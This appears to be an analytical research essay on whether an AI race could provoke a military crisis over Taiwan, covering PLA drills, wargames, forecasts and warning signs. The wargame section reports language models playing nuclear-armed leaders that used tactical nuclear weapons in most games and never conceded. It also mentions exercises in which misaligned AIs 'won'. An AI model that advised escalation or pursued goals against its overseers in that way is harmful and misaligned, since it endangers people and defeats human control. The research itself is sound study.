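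In November, the PLA practised landing troops in Fujian province, which faces Taiwan. The Korea Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026) reported that civilian vessels formed a floating bridge about 800 metres long. A security official described the drill as practice for seizing small islands quickly, but also said it was routine and apparently part of an annual exercise that had started later than in previous years. A drill can therefore be both a rehearsal for an attack and routine training. China's defence ministry called its training "entirely legitimate and reasonable".

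The fleet barely showed up in Taiwan's daily figures. The average for November was 7.67 naval vessels a day, the highest of any month in 2026 but only slightly above Lin and colleagues' monthly average for May 2024 to December 2025, which is equivalent to about 7.3 a day. Most of the 100 vessels must have been outside the area that the daily reports cover, so someone who relied on those reports could have missed one of China's largest naval deployments.

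November had the most flights of any month in 2026, at 294, but November 2025 had 402. The daily peak came on 2 November, when Taiwan counted 49 aircraft. The ministry announced no patrol that day and reported no crossings of the median line. Connell notes that no allied warship passed through the strait that month and that Washington did not notify Congress of any arms sale to Taiwan, so two of the usual explanations do not apply. The increase came just after a party meeting in late October that confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers. Attrill had found that flights fell around such meetings, so the PLA may have been catching up on training.

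Political motives are easier to see when the PLA flies less. From 14 to 20 November, a week that included the summit, it averaged four aircraft a day. It flew none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. Beijing may have wanted to keep the summit calm and avoid helping Lai's party in the elections, although the PLA had shown no such restraint before the 2025 recall votes. The rule on rented computing came out during the week of the summit. If it angered Beijing enough to consider a show of force, Beijing evidently cared more about the summit.

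A similar cluster of military activity had occurred that summer. Within about two weeks, Chinese and Russian bombers flew near Japan, the two countries' navies exercised together, and a Chinese submarine fired a missile some 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific. Experts quoted in CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) said that different services had planned these activities separately and that there was no public evidence of central coordination, but they thought the activities reinforced each other. A foreign government might feel pressured as if by a single campaign, even if no one in Beijing had planned one.

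### American, Japanese and Taiwanese movements

Chinese analysts have the same difficulty interpreting American movements. The clearest American signal came in March 1996, when President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during China's missile tests and officials said publicly why they were going. Most American movements are more ambiguous. The EurAsian Times reported that two American carriers and an amphibious assault ship were in the western Pacific around the time of Justice Mission. The US Naval Institute, an independent body that tracks the fleet, described one carrier's operations as "routine", the word Beijing used for its own carrier in November 2026.

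In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese naval attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japanese forces to fight. China announced several exercises within days. In December Chinese fighters locked their radars onto Japanese aircraft, and Chinese and Russian bombers flew together towards Tokyo, according to Lin and colleagues. The evidence that China's military was responding to Takaichi's remarks is stronger than the evidence that it has responded to any chip control, because Beijing openly condemned the remarks, acted quickly and directed much of the activity at Japan.

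A military movement may have other causes besides the event it closely follows. In April 2026 a Japanese warship passed through the Taiwan Strait, and on 20 April the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* sailed south through it. QOSHE's *China’s Liaoning Carrier Heads South* (2026) argues that the carrier's passage was more than an angry reply to Japan, because American and Philippine forces were also holding a large exercise with record Japanese participation, and a meeting between Trump and Xi was approaching.

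The United States and its allies also use exercises both to train for war and to show resolve. The US Marine Corps planned to take anti-ship missiles to Yonaguni, a Japanese island about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, for the Keen Sword exercise held with Japan from 19 to 29 October 2026. Connell reports that the missiles have a range of about 185 kilometres. From Yonaguni, they could hit ships off Taiwan's north-eastern coast. China began drills in the western Pacific at about the same time. Either side could have seen the other's exercise as the reason for its own, although both had probably planned theirs long before.

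Taiwan's movements are mostly defensive, but China has to interpret them too. During Strait Thunder, Taiwan deployed aircraft, ships and land-based missiles. Its defence ministry also plans to hire civilian fishing boats and aircraft to survey beaches where the PLA might land.

In AI 2027, both sides move forces around Taiwan soon after a theft and a round of cyberattacks. Distance would limit how quickly the United States could send ships from home. The carrier *Abraham Lincoln* left San Diego in late November 2025 and reached Guam on 11 December, so it was at sea before Washington approved the arms sale that preceded Justice Mission. To respond within days, a government would have to use forces already in the region, and its rival would find those forces' movements the hardest to distinguish from routine operations.

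## What happens when a crisis over AI is played out in exercises?

No government is yet known to have moved warships towards Taiwan because of an AI model, so researchers who want to study such a crisis have to invent one. They can ask officials and specialists to act it out, simulate it on a computer, or have language models play the leaders. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, arguments that AI makes crises less stable have had little testing outside the scholarly literature, so even rough experiments are useful.

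### What each kind of game does

In a *tabletop exercise*, people take roles such as secretary of defence, read a description of a crisis and discuss what to do. A facilitator then tells them what happened next. There are few rules and often no opposing team. A *wargame* has opposing sides, and rules or calculations settle the result of each move, such as how many ships in a convoy survive a submarine attack. In a *computer simulation*, a program also makes the decisions, so researchers can run it thousands of times and change one assumption at a time. (Mathematical models of preventive war and AI races are simpler still, with only a few payoffs and probabilities.)

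None of these methods produces a probability by itself. The designers usually start the story after something has already gone wrong. A game that opens with a blockade can show how a blockade might develop, but not how often one would begin. The players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

The number of games is also too small to give a reliable estimate of how often a crisis would lead to war. In one set of five games about a blockade of Taiwan, two ended in general war. Even if the five had been drawn at random from real crises, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%, and they weren't random, since the same people designed all five. Running a computer simulation thousands of times would narrow the range, but it would only show more precisely what the programmed rules produce.

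### An AGI crisis in Washington

RAND has run a series of tabletop exercises about AGI called Infinite Potential. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who agree on advice for the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders as players. Each session lasted two hours, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies an average of about 13 players per session.

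*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario close to the situation in AI 2027. In the first turn, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI.

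The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers go faster, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about whether the first country to develop AGI would gain a first-mover advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding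 with Beijing. The players' sense of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI.

These results support one link in the forecast, because they show that people who believe in a decisive lead may favour riskier policies, whether or not the lead is real. But the players already had beliefs before the exercise, and someone who distrusted China might have found the argument about first-mover advantage convincing for that reason. To separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of believing in a lead, RAND could give randomly chosen groups different intelligence about how long an AGI lead would last and compare their advice, though this would take more than six sessions.

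Two Moonshots also covers only the American side. The scenario supplied China's actions, so the players couldn't discover how Beijing would respond to an American crash programme. (In April 2026 RAND published Breakwater, a simulation of the rivalry between the two countries.) RAND's main findings from Two Moonshots mention neither Taiwan nor an attack on Chinese data centres. The players had two hours, whereas the American government spent about 20 months considering whether to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

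### The exercises behind AI 2027

In the exercises run by AI Futures Project, some of which informed AI 2027, one person plays China and others play the American government, the AI companies and Europe. Another plays the AI systems, whose goals may or may not match what people want. A session can last six hours or more. Little about the results is public, partly because the players agree not to reveal who took part.

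One player has described two versions of the exercise. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and alarmed about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had these traits instead, and the AIs won easily. China couldn't persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposals, because the United States had much more compute and influence. China also had little time, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Two games are weak evidence, but the designers' choice of which government would be cautious seems to have mattered more than anything the players did.

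Taiwan became important in the second game after non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's stock of AI chips. Each month of Taiwanese production then added proportionally more to the compute that remained. For example, if Taiwan's factories normally add 5% to the world's compute each month, they would add 10% after an attack that destroyed half the existing stock. Bombing data centres could therefore give both governments a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan, even if their original dispute had nothing to do with the island.

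Exercises are good for finding connections like this one. They are much weaker evidence that events would unfold as in AI 2027, because the same organisation produced both the scenario and the exercises. If both assume that AI will improve very quickly, any resemblance between them comes partly from that shared assumption.

### Invasion and blockade

CSIS has run two large sets of wargames about a war over Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023) describes 24 runs of a game simulating a Chinese amphibious invasion. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, and Taiwan remained autonomous. But American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of people, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily, and Taiwan's economy was in ruins. When the designers assumed that Taiwan would fight alone, China won.

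*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 later games about a blockade that begins in 2028. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side could go. At China's lowest level, its coast guard and maritime militia boarded merchant ships. The higher levels added submarines and mines, then open attacks on shipping, and finally a wider war. The levels for Taiwan and the United States ran from a cautious Taiwan fighting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. Fixing the levels let the researchers study each kind of fight separately and see when a commander would have a military reason to escalate.

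Taiwan's armed forces could defeat China's coast guard and militia without help. They did much worse against submarines and mines, and 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan were lost unless the United States intervened. Natural gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario. Coal ran out after seven weeks and oil after 20 weeks if no new supplies arrived.

CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a game in which American and Taiwanese convoys fought their way through a blockade of Taiwan. The convoys lost more than 100 merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Taiwan's electricity production fell to as low as 35% of its peacetime level but recovered within the 20 weeks of the game. During the shortage, chip factories would have had to compete with hospitals and water pumps for electricity. A blockade could therefore stop the production of AI chips for weeks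 even if it eventually failed.

In the other five games, the teams chose their own level of force. Most were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each apparent escalation with a small one. Two of these games grew into a general war, in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. In others, the teams found a way to limit the violence. The rules excluded nuclear weapons, so the players could attack a nuclear power's homeland without fearing nuclear retaliation, which would be real leaders' greatest fear. That may have made general war more likely in the games than in reality.

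Both sets of games take the start of the conflict as given. Cancian takes no position on how likely Chinese military action is. In the opening story, Xi starts the blockade because of a long-held plan, internal pressures or a provocation by Taiwan, not because of an AI race.

At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that Beijing could call its operation a *quarantine*, which unlike a blockade isn't legally an act of war, and claim to be enforcing Chinese law within its own country. He thought an alleged violation over making or exporting chips could be the trigger. Taipei's planned ban on AI chip exports to China might provide such a pretext, though Beijing has shown no sign of using it that way. Swift also thought analysts spend too much time estimating how likely a blockade is, because the answer depends on world events at the time.

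### Language models as national leaders

Games with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The states were invented but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

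In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. Both moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons aimed at military targets) in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Threats of a full nuclear attack on cities occurred in 76% of games. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

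Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of causing an accident, and there were about 13 such actions per game. At 15%, about 88% of games would have at least one accident, close to the 86% that Payne observed. Without accidents, all-out war would have been very rare, even among models that readily used smaller nuclear weapons.

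GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one story, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation, which strongly encouraged a nuclear attack.

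No people played these games, so Payne's study can't show whether human players would have used nuclear weapons less often under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Rivera and colleagues also found in 2024 that models tended to escalate. According to Discover's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*, they used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and had a single model play every country in each game.

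### How the scoring rewarded escalation

Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A side that used nuclear weapons against conventional forces gained an additional advantage. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A big enough lead in territory won the game immediately. Nuclear attacks wore down both armies, but the score did not include dead civilians or ruined cities.

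A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost ground and received nothing for it. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Khrushchev got American concessions for withdrawing his missiles. The stories also discouraged compromise. In one, the leader's allies had said they would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down.

The models had no access to the numbers behind these rules, but they could learn from the results of earlier moves. Still, the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the story about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini escalated much further in the same story. Payne suspects that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 more restrained, although he can't prove this from outside the company.

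### Would any of this happen with real leaders?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that such studies distract attention from more realistic dangers, such as arms races, misjudgements and weapons that leave people less time to think. It also argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision, American law calls for a human in the loop, and political leaders wouldn't want to give up the most important choice of their lives. None of the PLA requests for AI that CSET examined involved nuclear decisions, though secret programmes wouldn't appear among them.

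Payne agrees that nobody proposes to put language models in charge of nuclear weapons, but says that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and may use it more to judge whether a crisis is escalating. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession could narrow a leader's options even if the leader makes the final decision. The AI Frontiers article argues that leaders wouldn't blindly follow advice that went against their own judgement. That seems right for a nuclear launch, but it is less convincing for smaller questions, such as whether a group of Chinese ships is training or starting a blockade, where leaders depend on information from their staff and software.

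Payne also hopes that models can stand in for people in large numbers of games, once researchers know where the two behave alike. To learn that, researchers would need people to play the same games under the same rules. They would also have to update the comparison regularly, because newer models have already replaced the three he tested.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) held a tabletop exercise with human players about the use of nuclear weapons within one region, then trained a language model on the data and used it to generate more versions of the conflict. It concluded that limited nuclear use wouldn't automatically lead to an all-out exchange. But a model trained on an exercise will tend to reproduce the exercise's assumptions, so the extra versions are not independent evidence for that conclusion.

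### The part nobody has played

The games differ most in what the designers decided before anyone made a move.

| Game | How the crisis starts | Part played by AI | Who decides for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Reports of a Chinese AGI programme | Subject of the crisis | The written scenario |
| AI Futures Project exercises | AI approaches superintelligence | Subject of the crisis, with its own player | A player |
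| CSIS invasion games | China invades Taiwan | Not the cause | A team of players |
| CSIS blockade games | China blockades Taiwan | Not the cause | A team of players |
| King's College games | Dispute between two invented states | Language models play both leaders | China isn't in the game |

The Taiwan wargames begin with a military crisis already under way, whereas the AI exercises begin before one. Only the AI Futures Project exercises allow a dispute over AI to spread to Taiwan, and little has been published about how often this happens. The two free-play blockade games that ended in general war therefore provide no evidence about the effect of an AI lead, and RAND's players never had to decide what to do about Chinese ships near the island.

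A better test would begin with an ordinary period of tension. The Chinese team could choose between spying, sabotage, trade restrictions, military movements and waiting, and an American team would have to interpret its choices. Half the groups, chosen at random, would learn of a breakthrough by an American AI company. If those groups sent forces towards Taiwan no more often than the others, the link between AI and a Taiwan crisis would look weak, at least among the people who played.

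## How likely is such a crisis, and what would give warning of it?

Prediction markets, panels of forecasters and intelligence agencies estimate how likely a crisis over Taiwan is, which exercises can't show. Recent estimates of the chance of an invasion range from 7% to 37%, but much of the difference comes from the length of time each one covers.

### The estimates

On Polymarket, an online betting market, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so its price is a rough estimate of the probability. The contract "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?" stood at 15.5 cents on 16 June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). Five weeks earlier, traders had put the chance of an invasion during 2026 at 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). They had bet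 nearly $26 million on that question but less than $1 million on the one with the 2027 deadline.

McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, cite a group of about 800 forecasters who put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years at 37%. McGuire, who came fourth out of 3,909 in a forecasting competition on the war in Ukraine, puts it at 25%. The essay warns that some of its figures may be out of date.

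The table shows these estimates as annual risks, assuming the risk is the same every year. It also includes two estimates from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Only the first row gives the exact wording of the question.

| Question | Source and date | Estimate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?" | Polymarket, June 2026 | 15.5% | 10% |
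| Invasion during 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Manifold, around January 2026 | 22% | 12% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold, around January 2026 | 37% | 11% |
| Invasion within ten years | About 800 forecasters | 37% | 4.5% |
| Invasion within ten years | McGuire | 25% | 3% |

When adjusted to cover the same length of time, the four market prices are close to one another and at least twice as high as the ten-year forecasts. Traders may think the danger is greatest in the next few years. But market prices can also exaggerate small risks, because anyone who bets against an invasion has to wait to be paid. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a price of 15.5 cents in June 2026 could reflect a belief that the chance of an invasion is about 10%.

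Estimates also depend on how an invasion is defined. Under an earlier version of Polymarket's question, an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taipei governs would have counted. Seizing Kinmen would therefore have qualified, though that would be a very different war from a landing on Taiwan itself.

Published probabilities for a blockade are much scarcer. CSIS surveyed 87 American and Taiwanese specialists at the end of 2023, and majorities of both groups thought China could already impose a quarantine or a blockade. Only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could carry out an invasion. These answers are about ability, so they don't measure how likely China is to try.

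McGuire and Ottinger cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 62% chance that the United States would intervene if China invaded Taiwan. Combined with the 37% chance of an invasion, this implies about a 23% chance of war between the United States and China within ten years. McGuire's own figures, 25% and 50%, give about 12.5%. Neither result includes a clash that began with a blockade or a collision at sea.

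### Official assessments

Governments seldom publish percentage estimates of the risk. In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies expected China to spend 2026 creating the conditions for unification without a conflict. These judgements appear in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which mainly covers the following year and uses information up to 14 March. It describes current plans, which Chinese leaders can change.

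The Korea Herald's *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* notes that a few months earlier the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. That statement is compatible with the later assessment, because a government can prepare for a war without planning to start one.

By October, American officials thought China was increasingly unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The article relies on four anonymous sources, including two serving officials, who said that the purge of corrupt officers had delayed the PLA's preparations and that Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth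 term.

That party then won ten of the 22 top local posts in the local elections of 28 November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, judges that this makes it more likely to win nationally in 2028. If the American officials are right about Beijing's thinking, the risk is low now and will rise after the 2028 election, which a ten-year average does not show.

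Some of President Trump's advisers were more worried. After his summit with Xi in May, they reportedly feared a move against Taiwan within five years (Kapper 2026, *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*). That period runs until 2031, so they could be right even if nothing happens before 2028.

Taiwan's defence ministry concluded in its annual report that China still can't mount an amphibious assault, and that China's recent exercises have all centred on cutting the island's sea routes. The ministry also thinks the purge has made Chinese decisions harder to predict, according to The Straits Times' *‘Unpredictable’ China strengthening air and sea control nearby, says Taiwan*. The American officials see the purge mainly as a cause of delay. The purge could have both effects, by making the force less capable and leaving fewer generals able to tell Xi so.

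### Where the year 2027 comes from

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that the threat to Taiwan would emerge "in the next six years" (quoted in John Quincy Adams Society, 2026). That period ran to 2027, the PLA's centenary. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order.

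Many people remembered the date but not the qualification. In *U.S. Intelligence*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Liang (2026) points out that the March assessment contradicts this common reading of Burns. McGuire and Ottinger add that it is unclear whether Davidson and Burns reached their views independently. If both relied on the same intelligence, their statements should count as one piece of evidence.

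Other dates that officers warned about have already passed. In October 2022 the head of the US Navy said he could not rule out an attack in 2022 or 2023. In January 2023 an American air force general, Mike Minihan, told his officers he had a gut feeling that they would fight China in 2025. An officer's job is to prepare for the worst, so such statements are poor estimates of probability even when they help to get forces ready.

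John Culver, a former CIA analyst, warns against treating a readiness date as a decision to go to war. In Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (2026), he says that if the United States behaves as though China has already decided on war, war becomes inevitable. Burdette and Demelash list a similar belief among the causes of preventive attack. Culver doesn't think war is Xi's plan. His colleague Jonathan Czin reads the purge as a sign that Xi takes a possible war seriously, but not as an immediate problem.

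### Forecasting a chain

Few public forecasts cover how the risk of a conflict over Taiwan depends on progress in AI. Delaney's estimates of how China would react to an approaching American superintelligence come close, but they concern attacks on AI development. McGuire and Ottinger consider the reverse, estimating that an invasion would add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe from AI or biological weapons by ending cooperation between China and the United States. However, they made up most of the inputs to show the method.

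A forecasting site could ask how likely China is to blockade or invade Taiwan by 2031 if an American company has automated its own AI research by 2029, and how likely it is to do so if none has. But a war in 2028 would cut off chips and delay AI, so early wars would more often occur in cases where no company had automated its research. Comparing the two answers could therefore make AI progress appear to reduce the risk of war even if it did not.

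Without forecasts of this kind, an analyst has to estimate the probability of each step separately, as McGuire and Ottinger do for nuclear war. They multiply a 37% chance of invasion by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the war turns nuclear, which gives 0.9%. The result depends heavily on the last figure, which is McGuire's own guess. They also mention forecasters who gave about a 1% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would go nuclear. Using that figure instead would lower the result to about 0.2%.

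The next table applies the method to a crisis over AI between now and the end of 2031. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step, assuming the ones before it | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leaders see the American lead in AI as a threat to their state | 30% | 30% |
| They respond with force or threats of force | 20% | 6% |
| They direct these at Taiwan | 40% | 2.4% |
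| The confrontation becomes a blockade or an attack | 25% | 0.6% |

The third figure is high because it applies only if Beijing has already turned to force. Using the much lower chance that China threatens Taiwan over AI in general would count the doubt about whether Beijing turns to force twice. Because the four probabilities are multiplied together, raising each by half would increase the final figure about fivefold, to about 3%.

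China could also blockade or attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that, over the same period, there is a 5% chance that a political dispute about independence leads it to do so, a 3% chance that Xi acts because American forces are busy elsewhere, and a 1% chance that an accident escalates. If the routes are independent, the total risk is about 9%, and the AI route adds very little to it. An analyst who considered only the AI route could assess every step of it correctly and still badly underestimate the chance of war.

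More often, a vivid story makes people overestimate how likely it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. AI 2027's month-by-month detail could have the same effect on readers.

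### How accurate are political forecasts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known tests of forecasting. Over almost two decades, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the predictions were little better than chance and worse than those of simple statistical rules. Between 2011 and 2015, his team did much better in a tournament run by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. The team found that the best 2% of its volunteers, whom it called *superforecasters*, kept most of their advantage from year to year.

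Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, whereas the important questions about AI and Taiwan run for five or ten years. In Tetlock's earlier data, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead. A later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan is closer to a border change.

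It is also hard to judge from past forecasts how well someone predicts rare events. Tournaments usually score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% will average 0.0099 and one who says 3% will average 0.0103. It would take about 400 independent questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A threefold error in the annual risk of an invasion would matter a great deal to governments, but nobody could detect it from Taiwan's record alone.

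AI systems are becoming good forecasters too. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, reported an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, where lower is better. If the trend continued, the models would catch up around the end of 2026. They have improved a great deal since then, so the best may already have caught up. But even a system that beats every human on short-term questions would have few past wars between nuclear powers to learn from.

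### How has AI 2027 done so far?

Readers can already check some of AI 2027's claims about governments. The table covers those for the period up to the end of 2026.

| Claim in AI 2027 | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026 | China has received about 10% since 2022, leaving out chips rented abroad | Close |
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | Estimates range from four to nine months | Right |
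| Export controls hold China back, and it smuggles chips | Both are true, but Washington has also loosened some controls | Mostly right |
| The Pentagon starts contracting with the leading AI company in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows adoption | It signed contracts with several companies in 2025, and adoption has been slow | Right, but it happened earlier |
| In mid-2026 Beijing pools research around one company and one giant site | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba still develop rival models | Wrong, as far as outsiders can see |
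| Chinese spies prepare to steal an American model | Public accusations concern distillation and smuggled chips | Unknown |
| Some party officials discuss a blockade or invasion because of chips | No public evidence | Unknown |

This is a respectable result, but the claims that came true were mostly easy to predict. Anyone who assumed in April 2025 that the gap, the export controls and the smuggling would continue would have done as well on the first three. The boldest claim was that Beijing would merge its AI effort, and there is no sign of that. The scenario also left out events that have affected Taiwan more than AI has, including the war with Iran, China's controls on rare earths and the purge of the PLA.

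The scenario's most important claims about Taiwan can't be checked yet, because it places the theft of a model and the military movements that follow in early 2027. AI Futures Project now thinks AI is developing somewhat more slowly than the scenario assumed, so if spring 2027 passes without these events, that would be only weak evidence against the scenario's reasoning.

### Telling a drill from preparation for war

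The most useful list of warning signs is in Culver's *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (October 2022). He argues that an invasion would be too large to hide, because China would have to prepare its economy and population as well as its armed forces. The table gives his main signs, how long before an attack he would expect them, and an innocent explanation for each.

| Time before an attack | Sign | What else could explain it |
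|---|---|---|
| At least a year | Factories greatly increase production of missiles, rockets and other munitions | A long-term build-up |
| Six to 12 months | The PLA stops soldiers and officers from leaving | Political pressure, as in 2007 |
| Three to six months | Most regular training stops while crews overhaul their equipment | Purges, holidays or tight budgets |
| At least three or four months | National mobilisation: provinces take over ferries, cargo ships, aircraft, trains and trucks | A mobilisation drill in one province |
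| No fixed time | Controls on moving money abroad, sale of foreign assets, stockpiles of medicine, rationing of fuel | A trade war or fear of sanctions |
| Late | Field hospitals near ports, blood drives, cancelled leave, hidden command posts | Disaster relief or an unusually realistic exercise |

The list has passed one small test. In 2022, some American officials reportedly thought China might attack Taiwan as early as 2024. Culver replied that preparations for such a war should already have been visible but were not, and China did not attack.

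Single signs can mislead, however. Culver's signs include a halt to exports of critical minerals, but China imposed one on the United States in December 2024 for trade reasons. They also include travel restrictions on elites and important workers, but China has reportedly restricted travel by AI researchers to protect its secrets. The halt to regular training is the easiest sign to misread. Flights near Taiwan fell by about half in the first eight months of 2026, which many people would take as good news, but Culver would also expect a fall a few months before an attack. Without mobilisation or the other signs, the purge is a more likely explanation than preparation for an attack.

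Evacuations are another warning sign. Russia began taking diplomats and their families out of Kyiv weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China might similarly recall its citizens from Taiwan, or move people and factories away from the coast of Fujian.

More recent work suggests that some preparations have become easier to disguise. In *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings*, Wang, Bernardo and colleagues used satellite images and ships' tracking signals to study a large PLA exercise in August 2025. Civilian ferries launched amphibious vehicles offshore, and civilian landing craft unloaded directly onto beaches. Military landing ships are few and easy to watch, but a build-up of commercial vessels spread over many small ports could look like ordinary trade. The exercise took place in good weather, and Wang and colleagues don't think China has solved the problem of invading Taiwan.

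That weakens Culver's argument about ferries more than the rest of his argument. China might hide the purpose of 50 ferries, but it would find it much harder to hide blood drives, cancelled leave and the disruption of passenger flights across the country. Freymann (2026) also writes in *Preparing for the Worst* that China could not conceal the logistical and political preparations.

A blockade would give much less warning than an invasion. China's coast guard could start inspecting ships with vessels that already patrol near the island, without field hospitals or landing craft. Culver notes that China has never carried out a large blockade and that doing so is harder than it sounds, but most of the difficulty would come later, in keeping the blockade going. If a dispute over AI ever led to a crisis over Taiwan, a limited blockade meant to force concessions seems more likely than an invasion,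 even though an invasion would have the clearest warning signs.

None of these signs would show that AI was the cause. To establish that, observers would have to look for Beijing publicly linking its military movements to a chip rule, a theft or an act of sabotage, or for Chinese leaders describing American AI as a threat to the state's survival.

Betting markets might occasionally give a few hours' notice of a crisis. Shortly before the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone bet that he would soon lose power and won about $400,000. American authorities later arrested an army sergeant, accusing him of using secret information. A sudden jump in the price of a Taiwan contract could come from a similar leak, or from one wealthy bettor acting on a guess.

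### How routine drills shorten the warning

Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said in June 2026 that the warning time for an attack was getting shorter. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* reports that Taiwan now bases some of its drills on the scenario of a Chinese exercise suddenly becoming a real attack. Ships already at sea with fuel and ammunition don't have to leave port in view of satellites, and crews that have practised a blockade need less preparation to carry one out.

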